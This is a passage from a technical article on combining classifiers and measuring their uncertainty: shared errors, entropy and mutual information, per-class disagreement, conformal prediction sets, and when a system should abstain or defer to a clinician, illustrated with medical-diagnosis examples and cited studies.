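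The count should be separate for each label. If one patient in ten is ill, a unanimous "disease" from the three classifiers is wrong one time in 82 and a unanimous "healthy" is wrong one time in 6,562, even when their errors are fully independent.

Held-out cases must also be truly separate from the training cases. When Faghih and colleagues split their image at random, nearly half of the test pixels were next to a training pixel. A simple method that copies the label of the most similar training pixel scored 0.93 out of 1 on that split, but 0.82 on a split that kept the two sets apart.

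Wrong labels in the test set can distort the count of shared errors in either direction. A mislabelled case makes every good classifier look wrong at once, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the images vision models fail on contain unusually many label errors. Cino and colleagues checked for this and found that 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels they could trace had a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope. The opposite error is harder to catch, because if the same mistaken rule produced both the training and test labels, the test counts a shared error as a success.

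Error correlations are useful for choosing members, but they are noisy when errors are rare. In 200 cases, two classifiers with 10% error rates make about 20 errors each, and perhaps 10 of those coincide. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) deals with this problem. A correlation also doesn't determine how often a verdict is wrong. Suppose each pair among three classifiers fails together on a different 5% of cases, and there are no other errors. Each classifier errs on 10% of cases and the correlation is 0.44, almost the same as in the example with 5% shared failures. But a unanimous verdict is never wrong, while the majority is wrong on 15% of cases, which is worse than any single classifier.

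Hossain and colleagues produced a similar effect. Some judges tended to favour one position, such as the first answer shown, and the researchers reversed the correct answers on items where those judges had strongly backed the wrong answer. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

### What diversity can and cannot buy

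Diversity helps when one member's errors fall on cases that the others get right. It cannot reduce a vote's error rate below the share of cases that every member gets wrong. In the example with 5% shared failures, even a very large panel would be wrong on 5% of cases. In Kohli's data, five models gave 90% as many effective votes as nine.

Adding weaker members can increase a panel's independence but lower its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the best trio. The panel's majority vote was less accurate than the trio's on one test (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number of votes is therefore a poor guide for choosing a panel. Kohli's panel was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than its best single member on one data set, although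 identifying that member in advance requires cases with known answers.

Some developers train ensemble members to disagree. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) finds that this harms ensembles of large networks when it makes the individual members worse. Most of these networks' predictions are confident and correct, and training them to disagree changes correct predictions as well as wrong ones. With two classes, one of the classifiers must be wrong whenever two disagree, so a pair that disagrees on 30% of cases has an average error rate of at least 15%. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, extra disagreement improves its Brier score only if it increases the variance between members by more than it worsens their average Brier score.

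New evidence seems to test a consensus better than telling a model to disagree. *Unanimously Wrong* presented each unanimous answer to the model again, with documents that argued against it. The model abandoned 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of its right ones. Telling it to play devil's advocate, without documents, changed none of 746 answers.

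## Entropy, mutual information and other measures of uncertainty

The number of classifiers that agree doesn't reflect how sure each one is, so developers also summarise the classifiers' probabilities with other measures. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the choice of measure is largely separate from the choice of ensemble, because almost any measure works with any system that has several members.

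### Seven measures from one set of probabilities

Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m gives class k the probability $p_{mk}$. The fused probability $\bar p_k$ is the plain average over the members. Several of the measures use entropy, which for any list of class probabilities p is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is the expected log loss of a calibrated classifier on a case, measured here in bits by using base-2 logarithms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have 0.5 each. The maximum for K classes is $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 bits for four classes. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats.

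The table applies seven measures to the patient with disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and to two made-up ensembles.

| Measure | Formula | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | Every member 0.5 | Half 0.99, half 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | largest $\bar p_k$ | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | largest $\bar p_k$ minus next largest | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote share | share of members whose top class is the displayed label | 100% | all tied | 50% |
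| Fused entropy | $H(\bar p)$ | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average member entropy | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information | fused entropy minus average member entropy | 0.06 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Variance across members | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2$ | 0.016 | 0 | 0.24 |

Most systems display the highest probability as their confidence. With two classes, it always ranks cases in the same order as the margin and the fused entropy, so showing all three adds nothing. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Fused probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give a margin of 0.01, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 0.10. The first case is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy (1.07 bits against 1.57).

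Some programs calculate the variance by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. With three members, this raises the patient's variance from 0.016 to 0.023, so a report should state which version it uses.

### Equal entropy, different problems

The two made-up ensembles have the same fused probability, margin and entropy. If the operator must decide at once and the treatment threshold is 0.80, both lead to a decision not to treat. The ensembles differ in what the operator should do if there is time to find out more.

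When every model in the ensemble gives a probability of 0.5, the models agree but can't determine the answer from this scan. Another model of the same kind would probably give 0.5 too, so the sensible next step is a different test, such as a blood test or another type of scan.

When half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01, at least half of them are badly wrong about this patient, whatever the diagnosis. It's worth having a specialist look at the same scan again, because they may see what misled some of the members, perhaps a marker pen line or an implant. Developers would also want this case for their next training set once the diagnosis is known.

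Mutual information separates these two situations. If exactly one member is right, and each is equally likely to be, mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which the operator's uncertainty would fall on learning which one. When all members give the same probabilities, the uncertainty would not fall, so mutual information is zero. This does not prove that the models lack nothing relevant, because members trained on the same examples can all be missing the same information.

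### The standard split and its critics

Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives the most widely used decomposition of uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{mutual information}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The labels are based on the idea that fixing one member removes all doubt about which model is right, so any remaining entropy must come from the case itself. Averaging this remaining entropy over the members gives an estimate of the case's own uncertainty.

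The arithmetic is correct, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They compare two ensembles that estimate the probability of a disease. In the first, the members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. In the second, half the probabilities are exactly 0 and half are exactly 1. Total uncertainty is 1 bit in both. In the even spread, only 0.28 bits of this is epistemic and 0.72 is aleatoric, while in the split ensemble the whole bit is epistemic. Yet the split ensemble seems to reflect more knowledge, since every member's probability implies that the scan determines the answer. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the models better than it measures ignorance.

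They also object that mutual information depends on where the members' predicted probabilities lie as well as how far apart they are. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two at 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11 bits. This dependence seems easier to defend, because a disagreement about whether a risk is 20% or zero matters more to most operators than one about whether it is 40% or 60%.

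The claim that mutual information can fail to rise when members' opinions spread further apart around the same average is mistaken, though later papers have repeated it. Mutual information is the fused entropy minus the average member entropy. The fused entropy depends only on the average opinion, so it stays the same, while the average member entropy must fall because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere. Mutual information therefore always rises. The example given for the claim doesn't test it, because the average also moves, from 0.7 to 0.5.

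Finally, Wimmer and colleagues object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before training, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, and so should the total. If the two maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for a coin toss. The aleatoric figure is only the models' current estimate, and it changes as they learn. Wimmer and colleagues showed this with two kinds of model on two image collections, using from 1% to 100% of the training data. In three of the four combinations, the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part shrank as the data grew. When they instead made the data noisier by lowering the images' resolution, for example to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply but mutual information mostly stayed close to zero.

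A display should avoid the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and translations such as "irreducible". It could instead show "the models disagree" or "the models agree that this case is unclear", which describe what the numbers measure.

Some developers measure disagreement without the fused distribution, by computing how far each member's probabilities diverge from every other member's and averaging over all pairs. The average has no upper limit. For two members at 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 6.5 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for mutual information. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* that the computation required grows with the square of the ensemble's size. Ten members need 90 comparisons per case. The average also still measures conflict, so it doesn't answer the main objection.

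### The loss function behind each measure

Wimmer and colleagues start from a list of properties that a good measure should have. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the measures follow from an earlier choice, namely how to score a probability. If developers score with log loss, the decomposition yields entropy and mutual information. If they score with squared error, as the Brier score does, it yields a different split for each class:

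$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \text{variance across members}$$

For the patient in the running example, this is 0.179 = 0.163 + 0.016. On this view, researchers who prefer variance to mutual information are choosing a loss function, and neither preference is wrong.

Changing the loss so that variance measures uncertainty answers some of the objections. The pair at 0.4 and 0.6 and the pair at 0.8 and 1.0 have the same variance, 0.01. But variance is still higher for conflict (0.25 for the split between 0 and 1) than for ignorance (0.083 for an even spread from 0 to 1).

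Alamri and colleagues also find a third term in the decomposition, the distance between the fused probabilities and the true ones, which can't be computed from the members alone. If every member assigns 100% probability to the same wrong class, both computable terms are zero, so "total uncertainty" leaves out the error that should worry an operator most.

They also show that the meaning of disagreement depends on how the hospital uses the members. If it picks one at random for routine work, disagreement is a risk, because the patient's result depends on which member it picked. If it uses the average of all members, that risk is gone and the disagreement becomes part of the fused entropy. Across many cases, disagreement is even an advantage, as the earlier averaging formulas showed.

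This reply explains why the measures differ, but it leaves developers to choose a loss. For an operator, the harms of a false alarm and a miss already define that loss. The same subtraction then becomes the expected harm of the best action now minus the average expected harm if the operator knew which member was right. The results below assume 4 units of harm for needless treatment and 1 for a miss.

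| Members' probabilities of disease | Mutual information (bits) | Expected harm now | Expected harm if the right member were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| all 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The pair at 0.6 and 0.2 has twice the mutual information of the original trio, but resolving the pair's disagreement would not change the decision, since both probabilities are below the threshold of 0.80. One member of the trio is above the threshold, so an operator with time for only one second opinion should get it for the trio's patient.

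### What a deep ensemble's disagreement contains

Mutual information comes from Bayesian statistics, where the "members" are all the models that remain plausible given the data, weighted by their plausibility. A deep ensemble is only a rough substitute, because its members train on the same data and differ only in random training choices. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) ask what such an ensemble measures if we set aside the Bayesian interpretation and consider only repeated training.

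On each repetition, the hospital might have collected different patients, and the random choices made in training would differ. Jain and Bates imitated a new sample of patients by randomly reweighting the existing training cases, and trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted set. This let them divide mutual information into a part due to the sample of patients and a part due to the random choices in training. Across four tasks, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the training part. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the training part fairly well, at 83% to 94% of its size and with nearly the same ranking of cases.

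This result supports the use of deep ensembles in general, but less strongly for small medical data sets. The data part was largest in relative terms for skin lesion photographs, which had only 900 training images. Combining the two ratios for that task suggests that the ordinary ensemble captured only about half of the full quantity, compared with nearly 80% on 50,000 everyday photographs. Neither part includes flaws that every repetition would share, such as wrong labels.

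Jain and Bates infer that developers who want less uncertainty may do better by training a larger ensemble than by collecting more data. This holds for the fused probability, which varies less between training runs when it averages more members, but not for the measured disagreement, because extra members trained in the same way disagree about as much as the existing ones.

### When the right answer is a spread

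Most tests of these measures use questions with one correct answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested them on language models using questions with several correct answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle". The researchers estimated how often each answer should occur by counting how often the corresponding fact appears in Wikipedia, which gave 35%, 36% and 29%. The model's true epistemic error is the divergence between these shares and the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

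Each measure's score is the fraction of question pairs in which it gave the higher uncertainty to the question with the larger true error. A score of 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy is the entropy of one model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning, and the mutual information came from an ensemble of three language models.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
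| One correct answer (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Several correct answers (MAQA*) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Several correct answers (AmbigQA*) | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

High entropy guarantees a large error if only one answer is correct, because a model that spreads its probability must give that answer too little, but the spread may be exactly right if several answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues give an extreme case in which each member is certain of a different class and the true shares are equal. Mutual information is then at its maximum, although the fused probabilities are perfect. They also prove that no formula using only the fused probabilities can distinguish a correct spread from one that reflects ignorance.

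The Wikipedia counts are a debatable ground truth, though counts from other text collections gave similar shares. The argument also applies to medicine, where the same scan can fit both a tumour and a cyst, even though a biopsy may give a single answer. For such scans, the correct probability of a tumour is between 0 and 1.

Fused entropy fails to detect wrong probabilities here, but it still has some value for detecting wrong labels, because even when a predicted probability of 0.5 is exactly right, the label is wrong half the time. Mutual information is worse at detecting wrong labels. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that it predicted wrong answers very poorly on ambiguous questions, and that adding a separate classifier for ambiguity helped.

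Ambiguity can also make uncertainty look too low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when a question leaves out necessary information, language models often settle on one interpretation and answer consistently. The consistent answers then hide the fact that the question is incomplete. A classifier that receives a scan without the patient's age or history could fail in the same way.

Results also vary between tests. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates a single language model's uncertainty from how strongly its answer depends on small changes to its parameters. The method worked best on questions with conflicting plausible answers, though only modestly even there. It was near chance on TriviaQA, where Tomov and colleagues' ensemble did well. Success on someone else's benchmark is therefore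 weak evidence that a measure will work in a particular clinic.

### Which class the doubt concerns

Entropy and mutual information treat all classes alike. Suppose two members examine two patients, and the fused probabilities for each patient are 0.6 healthy, 0.2 cyst and 0.2 tumour.

| Class | Patient A, members' probabilities | Patient A, $C_k$ | Patient B, members' probabilities | Patient B, $C_k$ |
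|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Cyst | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.025 |

The mutual information is also the same for both patients, 0.035 nats, even though the members agree about patient A's risk of a tumour and disagree by a factor of three about patient B's.

The simplest measure that shows this is the variance for each class, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed. Its weakness is that it almost vanishes for rare classes. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, however much the members disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing by the average:

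$$C_k = \frac{\text{variance of class } k}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

The formula divides the variance of each class's probability by twice its average. It comes from approximating the entropy curve near the average, so the values for all classes add up to roughly the mutual information in nats (0.033 in the example, against an exact 0.035). A variance of 0.0004 contributes 0.0004 for a class with an average probability of 0.5, and 0.01 for one with an average of 0.02.

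Toure and Stephens tested the measure on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They counted the two higher grades as dangerous because disease at those grades needs treatment. The network's weights were random, and 30 draws of them served as the members. The researchers then set aside the 20% of cases with the highest uncertainty and counted how many of the remaining dangerous cases the network had graded as safe.

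| Measure used to set cases aside | Dangerous cases graded as safe |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43.9% |
| Variance, dangerous classes only | 40.9% |
| Fused entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Largest $C_k$ among dangerous classes | 30.2% |

The per-class measure $C_k$ did best, but it still missed 30% of dangerous cases, which is far too many for a clinic. No measure of uncertainty can make up for a weak classifier. The advantage over mutual information almost disappeared when Toure and Stephens produced the members by randomly switching off parts of the network. A related score that counts only probability moving between a safe class and a dangerous one then did much better than either, and it also beat $C_k$ with a five-member deep ensemble. The formula for $C_k$ is least accurate for rare classes with lopsided predictions, such as 29 members near zero and one at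 0.5, and this weakness matters in a safety measure. Developers should compare several per-class measures on their own system before choosing one.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Choosing an action requires the calibrated fused probability of the class that would trigger it, but none of the entropies. Disease probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, but a patient at 0.2 should be left untreated, while 0.8 is right at the treatment threshold. Disagreement between member classifiers shouldn't change the decision either, unless the operator accepts an argument like Hill's that weakly supported probabilities deserve extra caution.

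How to rank cases for review depends on what the reviewer can do. If the aim is to catch as many wrong labels as possible, the cases with the lowest calibrated confidence should come first. Gillis and colleagues argue that whether to trust a label depends on whether the top two classes can be told apart, and they combine the margin between those classes with the variance across members. This measure makes sense when all errors are about equally harmful, but it can overlook a tumour in third place with a probability of 5%. Where one class is dangerous, the ranking should therefore use expected harm. If the reviewer will only look at the same scan again, the best candidates are the cases where settling the members' disagreement would change the action.

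For **detecting unfamiliar inputs**, disagreement should be summed over all classes, because nobody knows in advance which class such an input will resemble. High fused entropy is a poorer sign because ordinary borderline cases have it too. Toure and Stephens trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and then gave it data on newborn babies. The sum of the $C_k$ gave a newborn higher uncertainty than an ordinary patient in 82% of comparisons, against 80% for mutual information and 69% for the highest probability. Using only the class "death" lowered the 82% to 74%. Even the full sum leaves many unfamiliar inputs unflagged, and it cannot flag those on which the members agree. A separate check on how closely an input resembles the training data is worth adding.

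Researchers first proposed mutual information as a guide to collecting data. Cases on which the ensemble members disagree are good candidates for an expert to label, whereas labeling a case that every member puts at 0.5 may improve the models little. Since much of a deep ensemble's disagreement comes from random training choices, developers with a small data set should also reweight the training cases, as Jain and Bates did, to see how much comes from the data. Before paying for thousands of new scans, they can train the ensemble once on half of the existing scans and once on all of them. Jain and Bates prove that, under ideal conditions, doubling the data halves the mutual information. If the average member entropy stays high and hardly changes between the two runs, more scans of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the money is probably better spent on a different sensor.

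## Prediction sets and abstention

When it is unclear which of two labels is correct, a system can show the operator both, or give no label and leave the case to a person, instead of picking one and attaching a percentage to it.

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the true label with a chosen frequency, called its coverage. Developers usually build one with conformal prediction, which works with any classifier, including a fused one. They need held-out cases with known labels, but the classifier's probabilities need not be calibrated.

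Suppose a classifier gives each scan a probability for healthy, cyst and tumour, and the developers want 80% coverage. For each of nine held-out scans, they compute a conformal score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. In ascending order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

The developers then look up the score with rank

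$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where n is the number of held-out cases, α is the share of misses they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. A new patient's set contains every label whose own score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

| New patient | Healthy | Cyst | Tumour | Prediction set |
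|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | healthy |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | healthy, cyst |
| C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | healthy, cyst, tumour |

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the nine earlier ones, the score of the new patient's true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set misses the true label only if that score comes ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. By the same argument, 95% coverage requires at least 19 held-out cases, and 99% coverage requires at least 99.

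### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 80% guarantee is an average over both new patients and possible sets of held-out cases. A hospital has only one such set. If it contains nine cases, the actual coverage will typically be about 12 percentage points away from 80%, compared with about one point if it contains 999. If new patients' data differ from the held-out cases, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner, the rank argument no longer applies and neither does the guarantee.

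The coverage guarantee also doesn't hold for the individual patient. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, cite proofs that coverage for every case is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Even large groups can get lower coverage. When they built 90% sets for photographs of people at work, coverage was 89.7% overall but differed by 11 percentage points between age groups.

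Overall coverage protects rare classes least. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, 95% coverage allows the prediction sets to miss the correct diagnosis for 50 patients, and these can include all 20 with tumours. Patient B's set, for example, leaves out a tumour even though its probability is 0.15, which many doctors would want to follow up.

Developers can fix this by choosing a separate cut-off for each class, using only held-out cases of that class. The tumour label then stays in the set for 95% of tumour patients. This requires at least 19 held-out tumour cases, and many more for a stable cut-off. It also usually makes the sets larger.

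The 95% coverage rate is an average over all patients, so the label in a single-label set can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single label, and the sets miss the true label for 50 patients overall. If all 50 are among the 600, then 8.3% of the single labels are wrong. A hospital that wants to act automatically on single labels should count the errors among them separately.

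### Merging sets from several models

When several models each produce a prediction set, a majority vote keeps every label that appears in more than half of the sets. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) shows that if each set has 95% coverage, the merged set is guaranteed only 90% coverage.

On average, 5% of the sets miss the true label. The vote excludes that label only when at least half of the sets miss it. If this happened for more than 10% of patients, the average miss rate would exceed half of 10%, or 5%. The vote therefore excludes the true label for at most 10% of patients.

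With three models the floor is slightly higher, at 92.5%. Suppose each model misses 10 of 200 patients, or 5%. In the worst case, models 1 and 2 both miss five patients, models 1 and 3 both miss another five, and models 2 and 3 both miss five more. The vote then fails for 15 of the 200 patients, or 7.5%.

| How the three models' misses fall | Coverage after the vote |
|---|---|
| never on the same patient | 100% |
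| independently | 99.3% |
| always on the same patients | 95% |
| in the worst possible pairs | 92.5% |

The coverage of a merged set, like the reliability of a unanimous verdict, depends on shared errors. Developers who don't know how the errors overlap can build the individual sets at 97.5% coverage, which guarantees at least 95% after the vote. Gasparin and Ramdas also give a version that keeps 95% coverage by choosing the required share of votes at random, but the same patient could then get different sets on different runs. They recommend the non-random versions when people are involved in the analysis.

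If the developers have the models' probabilities as well as their sets, it is simpler to fuse the probabilities first and run the conformal method once on the result. The held-out cases then set the cut-off for the fused system, which avoids the loss caused by voting. Voting is mainly useful when each set comes from a different company or hospital that won't share anything else.

### People choosing from a set

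An operator given a prediction set still has to choose a label. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such sets help people choose. They gave each of 450 online participants one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, which was stated on screen.

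Conformal sets gave the highest accuracy on all three tasks. They raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations of the participants' scores over no help, and by 0.4 to 0.7 over the fixed list of three. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, so the benefit of a shorter list can't be separated from the benefit of knowing when the model is unsure. In a follow-up, lengthening the conformal sets from 2.5 labels to 2.8 lowered accuracy on the emotion task to 56.9%. The longer setting produced fewer single-label sets, which people used best.

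The model alone was right on 67.2% of the emotion cases, well above the accuracy of the people it was helping. It was also more accurate than the people on the Wikipedia names. People did better than the model's top label only on the photographs, and they did so even without help.

None of these participants saw a probability, so the trial doesn't show whether a prediction set is better than a probability. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They divided 600 people among four displays: no prediction, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with 95% target coverage. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible classes. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy distortions, such as blur, snow or frost, that the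 model had not been trained for.

On ordinary images, people with conformal sets were about as accurate as those with the other predictions, or less accurate. On the distorted images the sets helped more. The make-up of the test explains much of this. For the images that were hard for the model, the displays contained the right label this often:

| Hard images | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set | Average labels in set |
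|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shorter sets | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8 |
| Ordinary, longer sets | 50% | 90% | 90% | 52 |
| Distorted, shorter sets | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Distorted, longer sets | 10% | 20% | 90% | 91 |

The conformal sets did well on distorted images largely because they still contained the correct label when the other displays didn't. That was partly luck, since the guarantee doesn't cover distorted images, and each row is based on only ten images. For a radiologist choosing among six possible diagnoses, the equivalent of a 91-label set would be all six, which would be of little use.

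*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. With the cut-off of 0.30 from the earlier example, a set containing only "healthy" and "tumour" fits a tumour probability anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. If the action threshold is 0.50, the operator can't tell which side of it the patient is on. A calibrated probability would show this, so a set seems most useful as an addition to the probabilities, or in tasks with many labels, where a short list saves the operator a search.

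### Should the operator be free to leave the set?

Some systems let people choose only from the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this strict design with a lenient one that added an "Other" option. Their 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 images in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The strict design gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every setting worth considering.

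This result is surprising because the strict design makes a right answer impossible whenever the set lacks the true label. People who could answer outside the set probably rejected sets that contained the true label more often than they found the true label when the set lacked it. But the study used everyday images and a classifier that was more accurate than the people using it. A specialist who has the patient's history has better reasons to answer outside the set than a volunteer looking at a photograph.

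Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also chose the coverage level by how well people did with it, which makes more sense than using 95% by habit. High coverage rarely excludes the correct label but produces long lists, and participants did better with shorter ones except on very easy images. To find the best level quickly, the researchers assumed that someone who picks the correct label from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list containing it, so one answer gives information about many levels.

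The most accurate setting can still harm some patients. In a follow-up, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harm when a person would have been right alone but goes wrong because of the system. They show how to keep such cases below a chosen rate, and they find that reducing harm also lowers accuracy. Their guarantee depends on an assumption like the one about shorter lists, and no experiment can verify it, because a person who has already answered a case can't answer it again as if it were new.

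### Who benefits from the sets

In the disparate-impact study, Cresswell and colleagues asked whether prediction sets help with some groups of cases more than others. They gave each of 600 people one of three tasks, which were recognising an occupation from a photograph, recognising one from a short biography, and recognising an emotion from a voice. Some participants worked unaided, some saw ordinary conformal sets, and some saw sets with a separate cut-off for each age group or gender, which makes coverage equal across groups. Researchers had widely regarded equal coverage as the fair choice.

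It made the benefit less equal. The table shows the improvement in the odds of a right answer for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so 1 means an equal benefit.

| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photographs, four age groups | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
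| Emotion from voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

When prediction sets had equal coverage across age groups, people using them were slightly less accurate on photographs of older workers than people with no help, although that difference could be chance. A plausible explanation is that the model is worse at the harder group, so raising that group's coverage requires longer sets, and longer sets help people less. On the photographs, equalizing coverage increased the largest gap in average set length between age groups from 0.75 labels to 3.16.

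Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making set sizes equal instead. This fits poorly with one of their own results, in which a third, non-conformal method gave men's and women's biographies sets of almost identical average length, but the benefit was more unequal than with ordinary conformal sets. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) again found that equal set sizes, not equal coverage, were associated with fairer results, but they used a language model in place of human decision-makers. Shortening the harder group's sets also means leaving out the true label more often, and when the disease is dangerous, a missed tumour may matter more than an equal gain in accuracy across groups.

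### When the system should give no label

A system that abstains gives no label and passes the case on. The rule for when to do so goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970, and it follows from the same costs as the action threshold. Let d be the cost of referring a case to a specialist, including the delay, the specialist's time and the specialist's own mistakes. Referral is cheapest when d is below both the expected cost of treating, $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and that of not treating, $p\,c_{FN}$, which happens when

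$$\frac{d}{c_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{d}{c_{FP}}$$

If every error does 1 unit of harm and a referral does d, the system should answer only when its displayed confidence is at least 1 − d. When errors do unequal harm, no single confidence cut-off works. In the running example, needless treatment does 4 units of harm and a missed case does 1. If a referral does 0.5, the system should refer every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.50 and 0.875.

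| Probability of disease | Label and confidence | Cost of treating | Cost of not treating | Cheapest choice at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | disease, 98% | 0.08 | 0.98 | treat |
| 0.77 | disease, 77% | 0.92 | 0.77 | refer |
| 0.40 | healthy, 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | do not treat |

The system should refer the patient whose label has 77% confidence and decide on the one whose label has only 60%. The first two rows are also the fused probabilities that the product and the average gave for the same three classifiers, so the choice of fusion rule alone can determine whether a specialist sees the patient. If the loss assigned to referral is 0.8 or more, the system should never refer.

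Chow's rule uses one value of d for every case. Deferral replaces it with an estimate of how well this person would do on this case. The system hands a case over if

$$\text{machine's expected loss} > \text{person's expected loss} + \text{cost of the person's time}$$

Suppose the machine's expected loss is 0.6 on each of two scans, and using the specialist's time adds a loss of 0.1. The specialist's expected loss is 0.7 on the first scan, which is badly blurred, and 0.1 on the second, which shows an unusual cyst that specialists recognise easily. Abstention at d = 0.5 refers both scans, while deferral refers only the second. A second reader would not help with the blurred scan, which needs to be repeated.

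A system that defers can also hand over a case on which the machine is fairly sure, if the person is surer. A hospital could use the same comparison to decide which X-rays to leave to the machine alone. But the comparison requires records of how people answered many of the same cases, preferably the people who will work with the system, and those records go out of date when the staff change. Cresswell and colleagues describe a method by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) that learns a deferral policy for a given expert and combines it with prediction sets. They object that its designers hand-picked the images for their test with people, and Zhang and colleagues add that 15 participants per group were too few to detect a difference in accuracy.

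### Rejecting the output of a black-box classifier

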